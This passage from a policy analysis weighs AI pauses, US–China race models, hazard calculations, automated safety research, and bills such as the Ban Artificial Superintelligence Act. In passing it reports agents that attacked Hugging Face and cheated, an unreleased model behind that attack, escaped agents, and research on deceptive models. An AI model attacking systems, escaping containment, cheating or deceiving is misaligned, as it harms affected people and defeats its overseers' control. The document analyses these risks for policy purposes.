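A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. Gan calculates that it would stay ahead by giving about 0.86% of its compute to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. This seems surprisingly little and depends on the assumption that the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability. The lead would also shrink to almost nothing, leaving the leader no time to respond if it had misjudged its rival.

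Governments could try to lengthen the catch-up time. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, would extend it from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through chip controls, would extend it to 13.5. The two cuts differ in size, so these figures don't show which policy is more effective. In Gan's simpler formula, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

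If the model is roughly right, a court ruling that stalled American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less to learn from. Neither FAI nor Hwang and Levine consider this effect. If American progress stopped altogether, the effect would only postpone the loss of the lead, but a licensing rule would be much more likely to slow progress than to stop it.

### When a cautious rule raises global risk

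A rule that makes the leader's AI safer can still raise global risk if it gives a reckless follower time to reach the most dangerous level of capability. Gan compares several rules, assuming that the follower races at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

The table gives the probability of a catastrophe from either country's AI. The middle column applies if the first country to complete the 18-month stretch of development can end the danger from both, for example by defending the world against the other's AI. The last column applies if it can't.

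| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |

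These percentages depend on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader that develops at full speed without a rival, so the comparisons between rules are more useful than the percentages themselves.

A risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's AI from 75% to 65% if one ignores the follower. With the follower included, it raises the total from 80% to 97%. This happens because risk is low early on, so the ceiling hardly slows the leader until its models are very capable. The leader then spends many more months at high capability levels, where each month is most dangerous. The follower uses that time to reach a similar level with less safety knowledge, and its contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Requiring the leader to use older models for research causes a milder version of the same problem.

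A pause at the start works better because both countries' models are still relatively weak. The follower may catch up during the pause, but mistakes at that level of capability are less likely to be catastrophic.

The finding that caution can backfire depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends once one country finishes. Under that assumption, delaying the leader prolongs the danger from both countries. If finishing first doesn't make the rival's AI safe, the ceiling is no worse than a race, but none of the rules in the table brings the risk below 86%, because the follower keeps going regardless of the rules.

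### Why an agreement weakens as compute grows

If both countries paused, neither would gain on the other. Gan estimates that after a 24-month mutual pause with safety research, the risk of catastrophe would be 7% if the first to finish ends the danger and 79% if it doesn't. But each country would have a reason to continue in secret. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and its rival gets 3.2.

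Whether such an agreement can hold depends on four steps:

1. Cheating must not pay. If a cheat has a probability p of discovery in time, it can expect 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p. This equals the 2.5 it would get by complying when p is about 32%.
2. Discovery must come before the follower catches up. With 12 months available, inspectors need to be good enough to find a hidden programme in about 31 months on average. If the time available were halved, they would have to find it twice as fast.
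3. Inspection must be worth its cost. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and won't spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, the most they would spend is enough to deter cheating only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months.
4. Compute keeps growing during the pause. A hidden programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years.

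The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country, even though the gap between their known models hasn't changed. The date changes considerably under other assumptions.

| Change to the base case | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
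| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a side that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

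These dates are quite sensitive to the assumed risks. Gan assumes that governments expect a 40% chance of catastrophe from a race and 10% from a pause, but the main simulation gives 80% and 2.3%. With the simulation's numbers, a race at the start is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than resume development after catching the follower cheating, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, to month 10.4.

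Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage just by overtaking the frozen leader. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first. If governments cared only about reaching that level first, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

As long as chips accumulate during a pause, each country has less and less time to respond to cheating. This general point is more persuasive than any of the model's dates. In the model, an agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would keep the response time from shrinking, but inspectors would then have to verify chip production too. The shrinking response time matters for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which envisages a verified five-year pause, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's base case.

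### What the United States and China have agreed

The agreement between the United States and China in September 2026 falls far short of a pause. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. In its statement the following day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

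An incident channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped agent, and regular talks could lead to limits. But neither would commit the two countries to capping training, counting chips or admitting inspectors. The day after the American announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", AP reported.

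## Does delay make advanced AI safer?

Gan's estimates for a pause in a race between two countries assume that the leader does safety research while it waits. Without that research, people would keep using existing models, and the next model could be just as dangerous after a year's delay. So even a country with no rivals needs to know how much its researchers would learn during a delay.

### State hazard and step hazard

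In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which build up while the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which come with a single event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a step risk. For AI models, state hazard is the risk of catastrophe that builds up each month a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard is the risk of each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows.

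To turn monthly hazards into a probability, one adds them up to get a cumulative hazard, H, and calculates

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A 1% monthly hazard of catastrophe adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The probability is below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

A hypothetical example shows how slowing down can increase risk. Suppose a developer passes through ten levels of capability, where each month at a level adds a hazard of 0.01 and each advance adds 0.05. At one month per level, the total hazard is 0.60, a 45% chance of catastrophe. At two months per level, the hazard from time spent at the levels doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, the hazard from advances stays at 0.50, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 50%. The slower path is safer only if research in the ten extra months lowers the total hazard by more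 than a seventh.

Gan has a simple test for whether a month's delay is worthwhile. The net saving is

v = mA − w

where A is the cumulative hazard still to come, m is roughly the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly hazard of the model already in use. Delay is most valuable when current models are fairly safe and later ones are very dangerous.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that delaying superintelligence also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers other than AI, including risky technologies and asteroids. This counts against delay only if a safe superintelligence would protect people from those dangers.

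### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator has to commit to rules without knowing how much a month of safety research reduces later hazards.

The scenario covers Gan's usual 18 months, starting when AI fully automates software engineering. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Because its own models speed up its research, the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs. The total risk of catastrophe is 75%.

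Gan sets the ceiling at 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Whether a regulator could keep both promises depends on four steps:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers would therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 months.
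4. They have 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the permitted 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could keep both promises.

The real requirement is higher, because the developer also needs compute to build the models. Gan's solution is to put all compute into safety research for 12 months, then follow the original development path with an eighth of the compute and use the rest for safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%.

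The 75% risk at full speed is based on the assumed productivity of safety research. If that research were half as productive, the risk at full speed would be 93.5%, so comparing 75% with 8% slightly understates the policy's benefit.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises (1 = assumed) | Catastrophe risk at the assumed productivity | Value to customers lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
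| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling at 1 | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The safest policy in the table gives customers nothing for 30 months, yet Gan assumes that the developer's compute keeps quadrupling every year. A company with no sales for that long could hardly pay for this growth, so a government or very patient investors would have to. The version with 7.5 months of safety research is more realistic, but customers would still receive only about half of what they otherwise would have in the first two years.

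None of these numbers was measured. Five of the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments: the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed, the 12-month limit, the number of companies, and an estimate that risk would fall to 40% if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated the assessments and cap as a 12-month pause and calculated that, for risk to fall to 40%, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

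The finding that delay can greatly reduce risk therefore comes largely from the AI Futures Project's judgment that it would. The 75% estimate is also high. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. If the starting risk were lower and the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity would not change.

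The model is more useful for showing what happens if safety research is weaker than expected. At half the assumed productivity, a developer that slowed down to obey the ceiling would be delayed by 25 months instead of 12. If the full-speed risk were still 75%, obeying the ceiling would raise it by 6.6 percentage points, because the developer would spend much longer with dangerous models. If weaker research also raised the full-speed risk to 93.5%, obeying the ceiling would lower it to 88.1% but would delay the developer by almost 33 months. The regulator would break its promise about delay in both cases.

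A monthly ceiling on hazard can also allow a high total risk. Thirty months exactly at Gan's ceiling would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policies in the table have a much lower total risk because their hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### Pauses that teach nothing

If researchers learn nothing during a pause and compute does not grow, the pause only prolongs exposure to the model that people are already using. The added hazard is the length of the pause in months multiplied by that model's monthly hazard. Development then continues as it would have without the pause.

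If compute keeps growing during a pause, the effect on risk depends on when the pause begins. The developer resumes with more chips and so spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of state hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything. A later pause leaves people waiting with a more dangerous model. The two effects cancel for a pause that begins in month 12.8, and any pause that begins after that raises the risk.

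Overhang helps in Gan's calculation, contrary to the usual fear, because Gan assumes that the danger of each step depends only on how far capability advances, not on how fast. If hurried steps are more dangerous than careful ones, rapid catch-up could cancel or reverse this benefit.

### Is slower progress safer in general?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask a similar question about technology as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that stagnation isn't safe once any dangerous technology exists, because the risk from that technology continues. Faster growth can lower total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. Their 2024 version adds that faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology. They conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

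Their main qualification, quoted in *Strategy* (2026), is that running risky experiments sooner doesn't change the experiments' total risk unless hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

If monthly step hazard is proportional to the speed of capability progress, doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard but halves the number of months needed to reach a given level, so the total stays the same. If monthly hazard is proportional to the square of speed, the total doubles. Suppose a law freezes capability for a year and developers then gain 30 points on Epoch AI's index in the next year, instead of gaining 15 points in each year. They reach the same level at the same time, but under the square rule they incur twice the total step hazard.

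If the state hazard adds risk at a constant rate h over time, and the step hazard adds it at a rate kv², where v is the speed of progress, then the total risk per unit of progress is h/v + kv. This is lowest at v = √(h/k), so a developer can go too slowly as well as too fast. Nobody has measured h or k for AI, and kv² is only an example of how the step hazard might depend on speed.

The argument is a stronger objection to halting technology in general than to slowing frontier AI for a few years. A law aimed at large training runs would not restrict most vaccine research or pandemic monitoring, although it would delay any help that stronger AI could give them.

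### How long is it worth waiting?

Some people who would die during any delay might have lived if superintelligence had arrived sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focuses on these deaths and counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

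In one simple example, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to about 1,400 by reversing ageing. Launching it immediately then gives people a longer expected life than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. That conclusion depends on an enormous medical benefit that nobody can be sure of.

The more interesting version lets the risk fall while people wait. The best waiting time is

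t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that comes out negative. Here p₀ is the chance of disaster from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The table applies this formula to a few cases.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
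|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research moves very slowly, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. A long wait is also unnecessary when research moves very fast, because the work is soon done.

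When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%. Most people would probably reject that, and a major reason is that the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting them would favour longer waits, at least if AI is the main threat to their existence. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says Bostrom planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but set it aside. It also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

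In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits only part of the paper, because Bostrom wants developers to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before full deployment.

Safer methods might also encourage people to take bigger risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Damon Binder posted in 2021, argues that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept higher risks than would be rational for humanity. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce total risk.

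### Should a pause come early or late?

Critics of an early pause say safety researchers need frontier models to study. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, predicted that a pause would bring a "winter" in alignment research, in which progress would stall and researchers would come to accept plausible but false ideas because nobody could test them. She thought earlier theorists had already misled the field in this way, for example by expecting AI systems to rigidly maximise a single goal. She also opposes a pause because she thinks a global one is unlikely to succeed and enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny.

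Her prediction was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. Researchers could still study existing models during a freeze on training, and there is much more to study in them today. For example, researchers can examine how the agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated without training anything stronger. A winter would become more likely if a pause lasted many years and researchers ran out of things to learn from existing models.

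Bostrom would put most of the delay after developers build AGI but before they deploy it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers could test the actual system and use it in their work. Safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, and then slower. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

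He would use test results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. But tests may be a weak guide. In his model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass about 90% of tests, and one with a 20% risk about 80%, so a few passes hardly distinguish them.

Gan's calculations give some support to both sides. Gan compares 12-month pauses during which capability researchers' compute goes to safety research. The developer then follows its original path.

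| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to begin | Risk if the pause begins at once | Risk if it begins in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

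In this scenario, waiting for better models to study noticeably lowers the risk only if early knowledge also becomes obsolete, and even then by just three points. Losing half of the early knowledge roughly doubles the risk, so whether today's methods will still work on stronger models matters far more than the starting date. But month 0 is when AI fully automates software engineering, so the table doesn't support stopping several years earlier.

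Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about how dangerous a powerful model is when a developer has built it but not deployed it. In Bostrom's basic model, AI causes a catastrophe only when somebody launches it, so keeping it in a laboratory for another month adds little risk from the AI itself. In Gan's scenario, half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard, the risk from the model that already exists. A pause that keeps the usual 5% of compute in safety research stops being worthwhile after month 15.9, because the existing model has become too dangerous to keep during a pause.

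The Hugging Face attack supports Gan on this point, since the model behind it was unreleased. The attack suggests that a late pause would be safe only with much better containment, though it doesn't show how large the hazard is. Bostrom partly accepts the concern. He expects that AI close to AGI could make the world more dangerous, and he gives this as a reason to keep late pauses short.

### Can AI do the safety research?

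If safety research depends on a small number of people, giving them twenty times as many chips during a pause would achieve little. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they have far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. They built AI agents that propose methods and run experiments on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can check its work. The agents did better than human researchers on this problem, a version of which people will face if they have to supervise AI smarter than themselves.

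*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced problems such as flattery and political bias in language models with little human help. It was one of several such projects connected with Anthropic that year.

The broadest test came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the company's model Claude found improvements for all ten. The best methods also worked on tests the developers had withheld and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had worked with. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap in safety scores, compared with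 20% for human researchers.

These results make it more plausible that a developer could turn spare compute into useful safety work. The success on larger models is also some evidence that early knowledge carries over, which mattered a lot in Gan's comparison. But Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the study covered failures that public benchmarks could already measure. Researchers who worry about catastrophe are often most concerned about failures that a model hides during tests or that appear only in much stronger models. An agent that optimises test scores might miss those completely.

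Automation would also speed up capability research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already help develop their successors and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. If both kinds of research sped up equally, developers would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with about as much safety knowledge as before. A pause on capability research that let automated safety research continue would avoid this problem, although some safety work also improves capability.

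Gan also tried a version in which safety research benefits from the total amount of compute it receives, not just its share. A 12-month pause with safety research then lowers the risk by 68 points instead of 55, and the monthly ceiling lowers it by 74 points instead of 11. This version may become the more realistic one if automated researchers can do work that now has to wait for people.

### What developers do with the time

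How much a pause improves safety depends on how the company uses its compute. At Gan's assumed productivity, a month's pause removes about 17% of later hazard if the developer moves its capability compute into safety research, and 8% if safety research continues at its usual level. If all compute goes to customers, the pause still removes 4%, because the developer learns something from watching models in use. A law that required only a halt to training could therefore achieve about a quarter of the reduction possible in the same month.

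OpenAI's decision to pause parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack is a real case of a short, late pause. Its engineers had a specific failure to investigate, which probably made the pause more useful than one on an arbitrary date. Repairing containment mainly reduces the state hazard of models that already exist. Showing that the pause made later models safer would require tests that OpenAI hadn't trained them to pass, and a larger improvement on those tests than the company's ordinary safety work would have produced in the same weeks.

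## Which restrictions would lower catastrophic risk?

OpenAI paused voluntarily and decided how to use the time. A law would have to specify when all developers must stop and what they may do during the pause, and current proposals differ a lot on both. The table compares five designs.

| Design | What it limits | What builds up unused | How it ends | Who is outside it | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
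| Copyright suits and licensing duties | Training text | Text, which stays where it is | Licence, settlement or ruling | Developers in countries with looser rules | Continues, with no extra money |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training, changing or releasing models above 10²⁵ operations | Chips and methods | A new department has staff and rules | Foreign developers; smaller models | Much of it might have to stop |
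| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading data centres | Very little | Congress passes laws that expressly end it | Countries with their own chips | Continues on a fixed stock of chips |
| Audits and emergency orders | Models that look dangerous | Little, unless an order lasts long | The developer fixes the fault | Foreign and smaller developers | Continues, and may end the order |
| Pacing rules and Plan A | Speed of capability research | Chips | In stages, or by collapse | Few, if China joins | Grows, if the rules require it |

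### Copyright suits as a safety strategy

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want to support copyright suits against AI companies, mainly to slow the companies down. They have argued for this on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where many people who work on AI risk publish. Lawsuits rely on existing law, so they can go ahead while Congress is deadlocked and the president opposes regulation. A loss in court would cost developers money and might delay them. Creators are also numerous and already angry with AI companies, which could make them valuable allies for people whose own worry sounds remote to most voters.

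The strongest argument for using copyright suits to restrict AI is that they rely on existing law, so they don't need 60 votes in the Senate. *The New York Times*, for example, sued OpenAI without waiting for a new law. But only the owner of a copyright can sue for infringement, so a safety group could at most pay for an owner's case or file a brief in it, and it would have little control over when the owner settled.

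The argument that they would delay AI development is much less convincing. Honouring opt-outs barely reduced the general capability of small models, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equalled about eight days of its recent sales. A duty to license all text would cause a longer delay, but a delay lowers later risk mainly if researchers use it to make models safer. Licence fees go to publishers, and a company that has to pay several billion dollars in fees might buy fewer chips, or it might cut safety research, which brings in less revenue than a new model.

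Critics also object that copyright has nothing to do with danger. The four fair-use factors don't include whether a model can break into a bank, so a judge would treat a poetry generator and a model built for cyberattacks alike if both had trained on the same novels. Critics also say a licensing duty favours rich companies. That has some benefit for safety, since a government can inspect five large developers more easily than 500 small ones. But the five would include all the developers whose models cause the most concern, and they would face less competition from more cautious developers.

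Some critics think it is dishonest to seek a ban indirectly by arguing about lost royalties when the real fear is extinction. This criticism is much stronger against people who pretend to care about authors than against someone who openly funds an author with a genuine claim. Even then, legislators might be less willing to trust a safety group's technical advice if the group became known for using unrelated laws to obstruct AI companies.

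The alliance could also be short-lived. Most publishers who sue want payment, and those with good licensing deals have a reason to want AI companies to grow. The movement could therefore lose some of its allies if the suits force AI companies to license copyrighted work. Overall, copyright suits look like a poor way to lower catastrophic risk, whatever their merits for authors.

### A pause above 10²⁵ operations

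The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act directly targets catastrophic risk. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning such a system, or deploying one that was still unreleased, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

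Epoch AI's compute estimates roughly show which existing models this would cover. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are above the threshold, as are probably nearly all of the leading American models since. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from 2025, was trained with less than half the threshold amount of compute, yet it scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are also below the threshold. The pause would therefore stop OpenAI from fine-tuning GPT-4, a model from 2023, but let developers improve several much stronger models.

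The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, which could correct this. The bill also bans some systems regardless of model size. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and self-modification.

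Today's best models may already have some of these traits. Reason points out that the sponsors described AI models as able to hack into computers and automate research when they announced the bill. METR's finding that Anthropic's models account for most of its recent speed-up also suggests this. If a court agreed, companies would have to withdraw their current models, including from internal use, as well as pause development. People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

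The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. In their one-page summary, the sponsors defined superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. In their later press release, which Orlando Advocate reproduced as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system has to exceed human abilities across most domains. The later definition is considerably narrower, since a model could match people at a wide range of tasks without surpassing them in most domains.

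### What would happen when the pause ended?

A new agency can take years to issue its main rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law. If the AI department took as long, and progress would otherwise be 15 points a year, the pause would hold back 37.5 points. Companies that kept buying chips at the fourfold yearly rate assumed in earlier examples would have 32 times as many by the end of the pause. With a catch-up share of one half, the jump would be almost 19 points.

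The department's rules might prevent such a jump. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before public deployment. The department could use those plans to limit how much larger each model was than the last. But a court ruling or a repeal could remove the department along with the pause, and developers would then have access to the chips all at once.

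The end of the pause would also depend heavily on the president, who could rush out weak rules to end it sooner or leave posts vacant to prolong it. Companies would find the end date very hard to predict, so some might buy fewer chips than they would under a pause with a fixed end. On the harsher reading of the bill, the ban on precursor traits would force current models off the market. Companies would then lose the revenue that pays for chips, which would reduce the overhang further.

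The effect on safety research is a more immediate problem. Much of this research consists of fine-tuning models to behave better, which the pause would forbid for every model above the threshold. Researchers also train small models to deceive people so that they can study how to detect deception. A ban on possessing a deceptive system would make that work a crime unless the law made an exception. The sponsors do want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they evidently expect some repairs to go ahead. A general exemption for safety work would be better, though companies would be tempted to label other research as safety work.

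Some AI company employees support the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Others who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wrote *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) in response to the bill's announcement, three weeks before the sponsors introduced the text. He is open to a temporary pause, even one of several years, and wants an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

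The sponsors partly address the worry about other countries by requiring their proposed department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. If an agreement took years, the pause could end before the agreement took effect, or the United States could be pausing alone while Chinese developers caught up.

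Whether the bill would lower risk therefore depends on later decisions about whether to leave room for safety research, lift the restrictions gradually and secure a commitment from China. If all three happen, the bill might lower risk more than anything else before Congress. Otherwise, researchers could learn little during a long pause, and capabilities could then jump when it ended.

### Freezing data centres

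In March, Sanders proposed a different limit, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill, S. 4214, would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. It covers any site where developers build or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with equipment typical of AI, namely liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts per server rack.

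A 20-megawatt site is small by the industry's standards, but it could power roughly 14,000 H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling. At typical efficiency, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. A developer might build just under the limit and argue that its work there was not "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. If the term includes putting new chips in an old building, the country's stock of AI computing power would stop growing and slowly shrink as chips failed.

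Progress would continue on the existing chips. At the invented growth rates from earlier, threefold a year for methods and none for hardware, the index would rise about 6.6 points a year instead of 15. The true figure could be higher at first, because companies could move chips from customers to training, and lower later, when a shortage of chips slowed research on methods. Either way, progress would fall further behind the unrestricted path every year, and very little of the lost ground would be recovered quickly after a repeal.

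The bill would end the moratorium only when new laws met a list of conditions and expressly terminated it. One condition is federal approval of AI products before release. The others would protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share AI companies' wealth, shield consumers from higher electricity bills, give communities a veto, and require union jobs at new sites. Hardly any of these conditions would make a model safer. The list also would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

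A critic in Asterisk magazine notes that the bill opens with warnings about extinction, but its working provisions focus heavily on labour and resource use. The critic accepts that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it could pass. Its mixed aims may help it pass, because voters who care little about superintelligence often care about their electricity costs.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Since no country has such laws, this would cut off almost the whole world from American AI hardware. It would prevent American companies from simply building abroad, and would hold back foreign developers too. But it would also give China even more reason to expand its own chip industry, which would make a later agreement on chips harder to verify.

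A limit on data centres is the better of Sanders's two designs for a country that wants to slow AI and avoid a jump. Its effect on safety is less clear, because researchers who test and repair models would have to compete with everyone else for a fixed stock of chips, and companies could give them fewer.

### The Brookings case against a moratorium

S. 4214 cites the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The following month, John Villasenor argued against a moratorium on training large models in a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He wrote that it would delay the technology's benefits and be hard to enforce, and that work would continue in other countries.

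The objection about lost benefits is stronger against some restrictions than others. A freeze on training would let people keep using existing models, and GPT-6-class models can do far more than GPT-4 could. People would lose only what the next models would have added, though that might include medical research. They would lose much more under a law that took current models off the market.

Restrictions on the largest training runs have become easier to enforce since 2023, because these runs now need data centres that draw as much power as a city and are hard to hide. But models that cost much less to train have become much stronger, so an inspector who watches only the largest sites would miss more. A unilateral American moratorium would not stop Chinese developers, though it would probably slow them by leaving them less to learn from. Villasenor's argument is therefore stronger against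 a long American moratorium than against a short one, or one that China joined.

### Why compute thresholds lose force

Any rule based on training compute covers less and less as methods improve. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He considers an international system that prohibits training above a compute threshold, moves all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and tracks new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing models, which he assumes couldn't cause a catastrophe.

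Algorithmic progress undermines such a system in two ways. Developers can eventually train a dangerous model while staying under the threshold, so governments have to keep lowering the threshold. At some point, developers can also train the model on a group of chips too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

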